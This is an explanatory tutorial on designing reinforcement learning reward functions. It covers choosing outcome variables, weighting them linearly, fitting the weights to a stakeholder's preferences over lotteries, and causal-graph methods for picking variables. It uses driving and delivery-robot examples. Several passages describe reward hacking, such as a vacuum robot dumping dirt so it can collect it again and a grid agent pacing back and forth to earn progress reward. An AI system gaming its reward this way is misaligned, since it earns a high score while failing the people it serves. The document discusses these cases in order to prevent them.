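# How to design a reward function: measuring outcomes, weighting them linearly and fitting the weights to human preferences

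## What a reward function has to get right, and the procedure in outline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by acting on an *environment* and getting numerical feedback. At each time *step*, the agent observes the environment's current condition, or *state*, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and a *reward function* turns what has just happened into a number, the *reward*. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects more total reward. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a robot arm, the state might be the position and velocity of each joint, and the action an acceleration at each joint. The method's large successes include programs that play Go, chess, poker and StarCraft, and the control of cooling in data centres.

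The reward function for a board game is easy to write because it can give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For most other tasks, the designer has to decide what the numbers should be, and the literature offers little help. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on designing a reward when no measure of performance exists. Five years later, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, found that best practices had received little attention, and most experts work by trial and error. The learning algorithm has no other information about what the designer wants, so if the reward function is badly designed, a stronger algorithm will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

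### Returns, lotteries and rankings

A *trajectory* is one complete run of the agent, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. If $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$, then the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose an agent moves across a grid of cells towards a goal cell, and the reward is −1 at every step until it arrives. A run of ten steps has a return of −10 and a run of sixteen steps a return of −16, so the return is simply the travel time with a minus sign in front. (Tasks that never end usually need a further device, a discount factor that shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite. A drive or a delivery does end, and the plain sum will do.)

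An agent rarely produces the same trajectory twice in the same task, because the environment is partly random and the agent may be too. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. A policy's *expected return* is the average return of the trajectories it can produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If the grid agent needs ten steps half the time and sixteen steps the other half, its expected return is −13. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return. With the board-game reward of 1 for a win, the expected return is the probability of winning, so the algorithm searches for the policy most likely to win.

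Most details of a trajectory don't matter. In the grid only the travel time matters, and in the board game only the result. Once we reduce each trajectory to its outcome, choosing a policy means choosing a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome a probability of 100%.

In a 2024 lecture, W. Bradley Knox, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested thinking of a reward function as a way to rank policies, rather than, as is usual, as something an agent learns to get more of. Once the reward function and the starting conditions are fixed, every possible policy has an expected return, so the policies are ranked from best to worst before any learning takes place. Changing a single number in the reward function may change the ranking. Knox uses this view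 throughout *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. It makes the designer responsible for getting the ranking right, and leaves the algorithm to find the top policy.

The right order is the one a *stakeholder* would give, meaning a person whose preferences the reward function is meant to express. A reward function is *aligned* if its expected returns rank lotteries over outcomes as the stakeholder ranks them. Knox assumes that the stakeholder has such a ranking, which is a fairly large assumption when there are several stakeholders. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, and society at large. They add that the weight each group should get may differ between regions, and even between settings for the same car. Somebody has to decide whose ranking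 counts before the definition can be applied.

The definition of "aligned" also covers only the problem that the designer gives the learning algorithm. Even with a perfectly aligned reward function, an agent may behave badly because it trained too briefly or got stuck. AI safety researchers use the term *outer alignment* for the narrower property of posing the right problem.

### Why sure outcomes are not enough

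Knox makes the central point with a toy example about driving. A car can reach its destination, stay parked, or crash on the way. The stakeholder ranks these in the obvious order, and a candidate reward function gives them returns of 10, 0 and −50. So far the two rankings agree completely. Now add a policy that succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4,$$

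which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

| Prospect | Stakeholder's rank | Return or expected return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 90% arrives, 10% crashes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes | 4 | −50 | 4 |

The stakeholder's column is an assumption about what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), who use the same example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write only that a person would "likely" rather stay parked than risk the crash. The assumption is safe, though, because hardly anyone would get into a car that crashed on one trip in ten. An agent that maximises expected return under these numbers would still set off. It would do so at any crash probability $q$ below 1/6, because the expected return, $10(1-q) - 50q$, is then positive.

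The stakeholder's ranking of the three sure outcomes doesn't determine how negative the reward for a crash should be. If success is worth 10 and parking 0, any negative number for a crash gives the same correct order. But with −1 for a crash, the lottery is worth 8.9 and the agent drives, while with −1,000,000 it is worth −99,991 and the agent stays parked.

One question about a gamble narrows the range a good deal. If the crash has return $c$, the lottery is worth $9 + 0.1c$, which falls below 0 only when $c$ is less than −90. So a stakeholder who would rather park than accept this particular gamble has ruled out −50, along with every other value from −90 upwards. Asking about lower crash probabilities pushes the bound further down. Eventually there will be some probability of success $p$ at which the stakeholder finds the gamble exactly as good as staying parked, and at that point

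$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{G(\text{arrives}) - G(\text{parked})}{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crashes})} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The left-hand side is the ratio of how much better arriving is than parking to how much worse crashing is than parking. In Knox's example the ratio is 10 to 50, so $p$ is five sixths. For a stakeholder who would take the drive only if it succeeds at least 999 times in 1,000, the ratio has to be 1 to 999. If the reward for success is still 10, the reward for crashing then has to be −9,990.

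The argument does not depend on cars or on having exactly three outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to express how much someone prefers one outcome to another as a preference between lotteries, given the standard axioms of rational choice that justify maximising an expected value. If someone prefers A to B by exactly as much as they prefer C to D, they are indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C, and the reverse also holds. The person never has to put a number on anything. A ranking of sure outcomes fixes only their order, while a ranking of lotteries also fixes the ratios between the differences in their value. Those ratios affect an agent's decisions whenever its choices carry risk, which they nearly always do outside board games and toy grids.

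### What can change without changing the ranking

If the stakeholder's ranking determines only the ratios between differences, a designer can multiply every reward by the same positive constant without changing the ranking. Rescaling therefore can't repair or damage a reward function. For example, dividing the driving returns by ten makes them 1, 0 and −5. The lottery is then worth 0.4 and still, wrongly, beats parking.

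When a reward function multiplies several measured quantities by fixed weights and adds the results, only the proportions between the weights matter. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes the weights as a vector whose direction alone matters, so $n$ weights leave $n-1$ numbers to find. The designer can fix one weight at any convenient size, with the right sign, and express the others relative to it.

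Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the problem, but some learning algorithms also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, and this can change it. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If an algorithm clips these to the range from −1 to 1, the penalty for a collision becomes the same size as the reward for arriving, and the agent trains on a different problem from the one the designer wrote down.

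Adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory doesn't change how prospects rank, since they all move up or down together. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) prove this for tasks of unlimited length, along with the corresponding result for positive multiples. But a designer writes rewards per step, and a constant added at each step changes the return of a long trajectory more than that of a short one, which can change the ranking.

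In the grid with −1 per step, a ten-step run has a return of −10 and a sixteen-step run has a return of −16, so the shorter run wins, as it should. Adding 1 to the reward at every step makes both returns 0, which leaves the agent no reason to hurry or even to reach the goal. Adding 2 instead makes the returns 10 and 16, so the longer run wins and the best policy is to wander forever. According to Knox, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policies unchanged if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, as do tasks that never end. The usual kind of task, which stops when the agent reaches a goal or fails, does not.

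Bowling and colleagues prove that if a stakeholder's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, it fixes the value of whole histories up to a positive factor and an added constant, but fixes the reward per step only up to a positive factor. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can therefore change the ranking.

### The procedure

Knox warned his audience that there are no best practices yet for designing an aligned reward function. He then offered what he called a sketch of possible best practices, in four steps.

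1. Choose the outcome variables. An *outcome variable* is a measurable quantity describing how a whole trajectory turned out, such as the time taken to reach a goal. The designer looks for the simplest set that separates the various levels of success and failure, and for each variable finds a per-step term, a quantity computed at each step whose sum over the trajectory equals the variable.
2. Combine the variables in a reward function with adjustable parameters. Knox recommends a linear form, in which each per-step term has a fixed weight and the reward is their sum, and he advises designers to "stubbornly try to make it work".
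3. Tune the parameters until the reward function ranks lotteries over outcomes as the stakeholder does.
4. Evaluate the result.

At any point, the designer may learn something that requires returning to an earlier step. For instance, if no choice of weights can rank a gamble correctly, the reward function may be missing a variable.

The driving example explains the wording of step 3. If Knox had asked only for the right ranking of outcomes, the numbers 10, 0 and −50 would have passed. He also pointed out that the methods for finding misalignment in a finished reward function can be used to tune an unfinished one, which connects the last two steps. For example, comparing parking with a risky drive shows both that −50 is wrong and which way to move it.

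Knox and James MacGlashan wrote a paper on the subject the same year, "How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives". Muslimani and colleagues, who built on it, credit it with the driving example, methods for identifying misalignment and an outline of the common causes. They say its main limitation is that its methods show whether a reward function is misaligned but don't measure by how much.

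Shi and Knox give the fullest later version of the procedure. The designer starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, works out what the task is fundamentally for, and finds measurable outcome variables for each aim. A graph algorithm then picks out an easy-to-measure subset of the variables that still accounts for the rest, and a series of comparison questions is used to fit the weights. This version makes most of the 2024 sketch specific enough for a person to follow line by line, and parts of it specific enough for a computer to run. It includes proofs and complexity bounds but no experiments, so it doesn't show whether people who follow the framework design better reward functions than people who don't. It is best read as a carefully worked-out proposal. At the end of his lecture, Knox listed validated best practices among the projects still worth working on.

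### How this differs from learning the reward from people

Readers who know reinforcement learning through chatbots will have met a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to domains where it is hard to design a reward function. Answering open-ended questions is one example. In RLHF, people choose the one they prefer from each pair of trajectories or answers, and a program fits a reward model to their choices, so nobody writes the reward function.

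The standard recipe, which Muslimani and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper, treats each choice as partly random. If the model assigns returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ to the two trajectories, the probability that a person picks the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}.$$

The model gives each of two options a 50% chance of being chosen if their returns are equal, and gives the better one about an 88% chance if its return is higher by 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

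Both approaches therefore rest on human preferences, and they overlap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) counts learning a reward function from preferences between stretches of behaviour as a type of RLHF, and step 3 of the procedure could use the same kind of data. The approaches differ in how much the preferences have to determine. In the procedure, a person first names the outcomes that matter, and the comparisons then determine a handful of weights. The result is short enough to read, and anyone who disagrees with the weight it gives a collision can point to the number. A reward model learned wholly from comparisons has to learn from the data both which outcomes matter and how much, and it may have no single number that represents the weight of a collision.

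The procedure requires outcomes that the system can measure, and Knox concedes that it can't measure some of the things people value. He also grants that long-run reward is harder to work with than demonstrations and preferences. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because a well-posed reinforcement learning problem could lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate or identify through comparisons. That hope about what agents might do with a good reward function gives no reason to think the function will be easy to write.

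### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to customers. Its operator, the stakeholder, cares about three outcome variables: whether the robot delivers the parcel (1 or 0), how many minutes the run takes, and how many collisions occur. We start with three kinds of run: one that the operator cancels before it starts, a normal delivery that takes 20 minutes, and one that ends in a collision after 10 minutes with the parcel undelivered.

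| Run | Parcel delivered | Minutes taken | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal delivery | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Collision on the way | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The operator ranks the normal delivery first, the cancelled run second and the collision last, matching the order of arriving, parking and crashing in Knox's example. Like the parked car, the cancelled run is the safe alternative that is always available. It scores 0 on every variable, so its return under a linear reward function is 0 whatever the weights are.

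In a lottery where the robot completes 99 runs in 100 and collides on the other, the average run delivers 0.99 parcels, takes 19.9 minutes and causes 0.01 collisions. The operator has to decide whether that is better than keeping the robot in the depot, because the ranking of the three runs in the table does not determine the answer.

A linear reward function for the robot has three weights, but their overall scale is arbitrary, so the designer only has to find two ratios. These are how many minutes a delivery is worth, and how many minutes or deliveries the operator would give up to avoid one collision. Adding a constant to the reward for every minute, perhaps to keep the rewards from being mostly negative, would favor longer runs. The three runs last 0, 20 and 10 minutes, so a bonus of one unit per minute would add nothing to the cancelled run, 20 to the delivery and 10 to the collision,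 the same as raising the weight on minutes by one.

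## Choosing which outcomes to measure

In the delivery robot example, the outcome variables (deliveries, minutes and collisions) were given. A designer usually starts with a vaguer goal, such as a good delivery service, and has to work out what to measure. A bad choice is hard to repair later, because the weights apply only to the outcomes the designer chose to measure.

### Outcomes rather than methods

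*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the usual rule that designers should base a performance measure on what they want to happen in the environment, not on how they think the agent should act. A vacuum-cleaning robot scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift can get a top score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the book's first edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning so that it can clean it up. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high return while failing at what the designer wanted. A better measure gives a point for every clean square of floor at every step, although Russell and Norvig admit that weighing dirt is easier than measuring how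 clean the floor is.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make the same point in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and ask designers to justify any exception.

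Knox tries two ways of breaking the rule in the grid. Suppose that, to encourage progress, the reward is 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. An agent that starts ten steps away earns 10 by going straight to the goal, but 110 if it first steps away and back a hundred times, so its best strategy is never to arrive. Suppose instead that the reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other. Going straight there now has the best possible return, but only if the designer knew which steps lead to the goal. If there is a wall in the way, an agent can push against it forever in the direction the designer chose and lose nothing, while an agent that walks around the wall loses 1 for each step in another direction. Knox also asks what happens if the goal moves. With −1 per step until arrival, the designer doesn't have to account for walls or a moving goal, because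 the return measures travel time and the agent has to find the route.

An agent rewarded for real outcomes may give up some of one outcome to get more of another, but with correct weights it does so only where the stakeholder would approve of the exchange. For example, Knox and colleagues argue that a car rewarded for saving fuel would still accelerate out of the way of a collision, because correct weights make avoiding the collision worth far more than the fuel. By contrast, one of the published driving reward functions they reviewed penalizes changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, and the stakeholder would get nothing in return.

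Designers often do know something about good methods, and it would be wasteful to ignore it. Sutton and Barto suggest building that knowledge into the agent's initial policy, or into its initial estimates of how much reward will follow from each state. (Reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide learning, is a different job from stating what the stakeholder wants.)

### A set that is small but sufficient

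A set of outcome variables is sufficient if it never hides a difference that the stakeholder cares about. To test a set, look for two trajectories that the stakeholder ranks differently but that score the same on every variable. Let $x(\tau)$ be the list of scores for a trajectory $\tau$. If the return depends only on those scores, then

$$x(\tau_A) = x(\tau_B) \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(\tau_A) = G(\tau_B),$$

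however the designer combines them. Neither new weights nor a more elaborate formula can separate the two runs, so the designer has to add a variable or refine an existing one.

Russell and Norvig compare two floor-cleaning robots that achieve the same average cleanliness, and leave open which is better. One does a mediocre job all day, and the other cleans energetically but takes long breaks. An owner who prefers one of them needs to measure something in addition to average cleanliness, perhaps the number of minutes the floor is too dirty to use.

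A version of the test also applies to lotteries. When the weights are fixed, expected return depends only on the average of each variable, so two policies with the same averages always have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they tried to measure a car's progress as the fraction of the route covered. One policy always stops exactly halfway. Another completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have the service that sometimes cancels than the one that always leaves them halfway. A second variable, 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, averages 0 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, so any positive weight on it gives the second policy a higher expected return.

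Passing the test shows only that nobody has yet thought of a pair of runs that fails it. The delivery robot's three variables fail fairly quickly. The robot could deliver the parcel in 20 minutes with one collision on two runs, but bump into a bin on one and knock over a child on the other. All three variables would have the same values for both runs, so a real operator would have to split collisions by severity. To keep the example small, we will assume that the robot is so light and slow that its operator regards all its collisions as equally bad.

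The designer also wants as few variables as possible. Each extra variable takes effort to measure, adds another weight to find and makes the return harder to interpret. Knox recommends returns with an obvious meaning, such as travel time or the probability of winning, and a sum of fifteen terms rarely has one. To check whether a variable is needed, the designer can remove it and see whether any pair now fails the sufficiency test. Without minutes, for example, a 20-minute delivery ties with a 50-minute one, so the designer keeps that variable.

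### Missing and redundant variables

A reward function that leaves out a variable gives no weight to whatever that variable would have measured. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that gets reward for progress but has no variable for the passengers' experience. It may learn to accelerate and brake violently, because any gain in progress, however small, increases its reward no matter how uncomfortable the passengers are.

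Suppose the robot's designer forgets about collisions, so the reward function includes only deliveries and minutes. One run delivers the parcel in 20 minutes without incident. Another takes 18 minutes because the robot pushes through a queue and knocks into someone. The second run gets the higher reward, however large or small the penalty on minutes is.

Including a redundant variable counts the same outcome twice. Suppose the robot always travels at 80 metres a minute, and its operator values each minute saved at 1 unit. The designer penalises each minute by 1 unit, then adds a penalty of 0.01 units per metre to encourage short routes. The total penalty is now 1.8 units a minute, or 36 units for a normal 20-minute delivery instead of 20. If the operator values a delivery at between 20 and 36 units, the robot will stay in the depot when it should go out.

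Fitting the two weights together would avoid the excess penalty, but no number of questions could determine each weight separately while the speed is constant. Any penalties $a$ per minute and $b$ per metre with $a + 80b = 1$ would give exactly the same ranking. If the robot could later change its speed, the ranking would depend on the individual values of $a$ and $b$, which nobody had a reason to choose.

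Outcomes often overlap only partially. Knox and colleagues consider a reward function for driving that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties include the damage a collision does to the car. But the collision penalty also covers harm to other people, and repair costs also cover wear from rough driving, so deleting either would leave something unmeasured. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car, then dropping the last part because repair costs already include it.

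### Asking why each objective matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a method for finding out what people want before anyone compares options. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a magazine column for oil and gas engineers that shares its title with his 1992 book, he distinguishes *fundamental objectives*, which matter in themselves, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. For a pipeline, following safety procedures helps to ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths and environmental damage. Reducing deaths and environmental damage is fundamental, and the earlier steps are means. Keeney evaluates options on the fundamental objectives alone, because scoring a plan on both safety procedures and deaths would count the same benefit twice.

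A designer can tell means from ends by asking why each objective matters. If the answer is another objective, the designer writes it down and asks why that one matters. Whether something is a means may depend on the person. For example, some people study for a pay rise and others for the pleasure of knowing things. The designer therefore can't apply the rule about outcomes and methods to a task without knowing what its stakeholder wants.

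If a designer kept asking these questions, every task would eventually be reduced to living well. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary, *Value-Focused Thinking* guards against this by requiring a fundamental objective to be controllable as well as essential, meaning that the decision should include all the tools for influencing it. An environmental agency might aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or damage to their health. Each objective is closer than the last to what matters, but calls for a wider range of possible actions. A designer can use the same idea to decide when to stop. The robot's operator wants quick deliveries because satisfied customers order again, but reorders also depend on prices and advertising, which the robot can't influence, so it is reasonable to stop at the number of minutes a delivery takes.

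The operator's first list might contain "keep out of crowds", "keep the battery charged" and "be quick". Crowds matter because they cause collisions and delays, and a flat battery because it leaves a parcel undelivered. The robot's three variables already cover these outcomes.

When people list what matters to them in a decision, they often leave out important things. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, and then to tick whatever was relevant on a prepared list of 28 objectives. On average, the 62 students who completed the task properly had thought of 6.0 of the ticked objectives themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. The students also ranked their objectives by importance, and 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, so the omissions were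 not all minor, even though people may tick things on a prepared list that they hardly care about. These students had already chosen a business school in real life, and there is little reason to expect a designer to do better on a new task, so a first list of outcome variables probably has gaps. Keeney advises people to write their lists separately, because members of a group tend to fix on one another's ideas, and then to try to double the length of their lists.

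Shi and Knox start their workflow with Keeney's questioning and end the questioning when the fundamental objectives satisfactorily cover the designer's original list. Their examples for driving are below (*jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes).

| First objectives | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration |
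| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

The questioning helps in the first two rows. "Avoid traffic" is a method, and a car that followed it strictly would take a long detour to avoid a short queue.

The third row is weaker because a car that brakes hard and stops just short of a child can have the same peak acceleration as one that brakes just as hard and still hits her at low speed. The measure therefore fails the sufficiency test on the outcome that matters most. Counting collisions would be more direct, and is easy in a simulator.

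### Outcomes that are hard to measure

Even when everyone agrees on an objective, choosing its measure involves a judgement of value. One example in Keeney's book is minimising loss of life. If the measure is the number of deaths, saving a ten-year-old counts the same as saving an eighty-year-old. If the measure is expected years of life lost, the child's death counts as 66 years and the eighty-year-old's as 6, so saving the child counts eleven times as much.

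Knox and colleagues also had trouble defining variables for driving. The penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A survey after each ride could measure passenger experience, but self-reports are biased and constant surveys annoy passengers. Whether a passenger uses the service again might be better evidence, but it is available much later.

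Shi and Knox suggest a remedy for each of three common problems. One is an objective with no measurable proxy, which the designer should break down into more concrete objectives that have one. For example, the designer might split passenger discomfort into sudden braking, noise and heat. This reverses Keeney's questioning, and the designer should check for gaps in the same way.

If the agent can't observe a proxy during training, Shi and Knox would replace it with an observable cause of it. For example, a simulator has no passengers whose discomfort can be measured, but it can calculate jerk, which causes discomfort. This is often the only practical choice, but it shifts the reward from an outcome towards a method, and the substitute is only as good as its causal link to the original proxy.

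Adding a second proxy to a weighted sum stops an agent from gaming the first only if the second penalises cheating by more than the first rewards it. Using several different proxies is recommended on the grounds that gaming them all at once requires behaviour close to what the designer wanted, but an agent can increase a weighted sum without gaming them all. Suppose the vacuum-cleaning robot gets 1 point per gram of dirt collected and loses 0.2 points for the electricity used in collecting each gram. It still earns 0.8 points per gram by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. Measuring the cleanliness of the floor removes this incentive altogether, but requires a better sensor.

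### Finding the cheapest set of variables

The questioning tends to produce more candidate variables than a reward function should have. Shi and Knox reduce the number with a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it causally affects. Each variable has a penalty, which may reflect how hard it is to measure or how good the measurement is. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for, and an algorithm looks for the selection with the lowest total penalty that *covers* them.

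A selection covers a variable if it contains that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of them. The idea is that if you know all of a variable's causes, you don't need to measure the variable separately.

Here is a small graph for driving. Speed affects trip time and jerk. Jerk and the road surface both affect discomfort. The costs are 1 for speed, 1 for trip time, 2 for jerk, 5 for road surface and 8 for discomfort, and the reward has to account for trip time and discomfort. Three paths lead from the root causes to those two variables:

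- speed → trip time
- speed → jerk → discomfort
- road surface → discomfort

Shi and Knox prove that a selection is a cover exactly when it includes at least one variable from each path. We can now solve the problem by hand. The last path requires either road surface or discomfort. If we choose road surface, for 5, we still need to cover both paths from speed, which we can do by choosing speed itself, for 1. Working through the other possibilities gives four covers with no unnecessary variables.

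| Selected variables | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Speed, road surface | 6 |
| Trip time, jerk, road surface | 8 |
| Trip time, discomfort | 9 |
| Speed, discomfort | 9 |

A larger graph may have too many covers to list, so Shi and Knox turn the problem into one about flow through a network. The flow runs like water along the arrows, from the root causes to the variables that need covering. The arrows can carry any amount, but each variable lets through no more than its cost. Formally, each variable becomes an entrance and an exit, joined by a link of that capacity. In the example, at most 1 unit gets past speed and at most 5 get past the road surface. The variables downstream can carry all of this, so the maximum flow is 6.

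By a classic theorem, the maximum flow equals the cost of the *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of links whose removal stops the water. Cutting a variable's link corresponds to selecting the variable, so the minimum cut gives the cheapest cover. Standard algorithms find it in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

The method needs a graph without loops. Trip time and collisions can each affect the other, so Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions, because trip time can be measured first. Where the difficulty of measuring different variables can't be compared, or parts of the graph are uncertain, they offer a rougher procedure that starts with the variables that matter and replaces those that are hard to measure with causes that are easier to measure, until the whole set fits a measurement budget.

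### What the cheapest cover loses

The lowest-cost cover in the example rewards the car for its speed and for the surface it drives on, and no longer includes either of the outcomes that the stakeholder cares about. Keeney's questions lead from causes to the effects that matter, but the covering algorithm then goes from those effects back to lower-cost causes. Shi and Knox argue that their framework makes reward hacking less likely because it bases rewards on people's objectives instead of on intermediate behaviour, but this cover rewards speed, which is an intermediate behaviour.

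The practical difficulty arises when the designer has to choose a weight for speed. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip on one road has the following results at three average speeds, and the stakeholder considers one point of discomfort as bad as one extra minute.

| Average speed | Minutes | Discomfort points | Minutes plus discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 60 km/h | 10 | 4 | 14 |
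| 120 km/h | 5 | 16 | 21 |

Suppose a stakeholder prefers an average speed of 60 km/h to 30 or 120. With a positive weight on average speed, the best choice is 120, and with a negative weight it is 30. A weight of zero makes all three equal. A single linear weight on speed can't express a wish for both less travel time and less discomfort when going faster reduces time but increases discomfort. Rewarding speed at every step would be no better, because speed added up over a trip is distance, so a positive weight would reward detours.

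The cover would work if trip time and discomfort were themselves linear in the selected variables. Write $s$ for speed and $r$ for the roughness of the road, and suppose that for every trip

$$\text{time} = a - bs, \qquad \text{discomfort} = c + ds + er,$$

with $b$, $d$ and $e$ positive. If the stakeholder considers a point of discomfort to be as bad as $\lambda$ minutes, the return they want is

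$$-\text{time} - \lambda \cdot \text{discomfort} = (b - \lambda d)\,s - \lambda e\,r - (a + \lambda c).$$

The last bracket is the same for every trip, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Weights of $b - \lambda d$ on speed and $-\lambda e$ on roughness would reproduce the stakeholder's preferences exactly. The linear relationship may be a fair approximation over a narrow range of speeds, but not over a wide one, since going from 30 to 60 km/h in the table saves ten minutes and going from 60 to 120 saves only five.

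Shi and Knox allow a linear reward function to contain nonlinear terms, so a designer could include one term for $1/s$ and another for $s^2$. Those terms would be predictions of time and discomfort from speed, and the designer would need to know that they are accurate. The graph also has to include every cause that varies. The example treats speed as the only cause of trip time, which is correct only if all trips have the same length. A 10-kilometre trip and a 20-kilometre trip at the same speed on the same surface would take different times but have the same values for both selected variables, so the cover would fail the sufficiency test.

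Shi and Knox's proofs concern only the cost of a cover, and there is no experimental evidence of how an agent trained on one would behave. Until there is, it seems wise to reject any variable for which the stakeholder can't say whether more or less of it is better, other things being equal. The designer can do this by giving such variables a prohibitively high cost in the algorithm. In the example, if speed is ruled out, the algorithm selects trip time, jerk and road surface at a total cost of 8, which is 2 more than the lowest-cost cover. The reward then measures trip time directly, and the stakeholder can say whether more or less of each variable is better.

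## Making each outcome add up over time steps

The delivery robot's operator cares about minutes, deliveries and collisions over a whole run, but a reward function produces one number per step. This is why the first step of Knox's procedure asks for a per-step term for each outcome variable. If $x_i(\tau)$ is the value of variable $i$ for trajectory $\tau$ and $\phi_i$ is its per-step term, the requirement is

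$$x_i(\tau) = \sum_t \phi_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Fixed weights on the terms then act as fixed weights on the outcomes, because the order of adding up doesn't matter:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(\tau).$$

When choosing weights, the designer can now ignore individual time steps and consider only how the stakeholder trades minutes against deliveries. Many designers never think about the total. In a user study that Knox describes, most of the experts instead scored each state by how desirable it looked.

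### Durations, counts and endings

When the outcome is a duration, its term at each step is the length of that step. With one-minute steps, the robot's term for minutes is 1 at every step. If steps vary in length, the term must vary too. One of the driving systems that Knox and colleagues reviewed has actions that last 2, 4 or 8 basic steps of 0.2 seconds, so a term of 1 per action would undercount the time that longer actions take. Another system calculates the reward every 0.1 seconds but lets the agent act only every 0.4 seconds. It gives the agent the sum of the four rewards, which leaves the total unchanged.

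For a count, the term is 1 on any step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. The designer has to decide what counts as one event. If the robot presses against a bin for three minutes, a term that is 1 on every step when the robot is touching something adds up to 3, while a term that is 1 only when a new contact begins adds up to 1.

For an outcome settled at the end, such as whether the robot delivered the parcel, the term is 1 on the step when the customer takes the parcel and 0 on all others. If the term were 1 on every step while the customer has the parcel, its sum would measure how long ago the delivery happened, and the robot could increase it by waiting at the door. Some outcomes also depend on earlier events. For "delivered without a collision", the state needs a marker that switches on at the first collision, and the term is 1 at delivery only if the marker is still off.

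### Changes and maxima

Progress is the difference between where a run started and where it ended. If $d_t$ is the length of route remaining after step $t$, Knox and colleagues' candidate for progress has the per-step term $(d_{t-1} - d_t)/d_0$. (The formula printed in their paper subtracts the distances in the opposite order, which would make a completed trip score −1.) When we add up the terms, every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*:

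$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0} = \frac{d_0 - d_T}{d_0}.$$

The robot's progress, as a fraction of its starting distance from the destination, adds up to 1 over a completed trip, whatever happened on the way. Suppose the robot has 1,600 metres to go, then 1,000, then 1,200 after a wrong turn, then 0. Its progress over the three steps is 600, −200 and 1,200 metres, which adds up to the starting distance of 1,600. The robot therefore gains nothing by going back and covering the same ground again.

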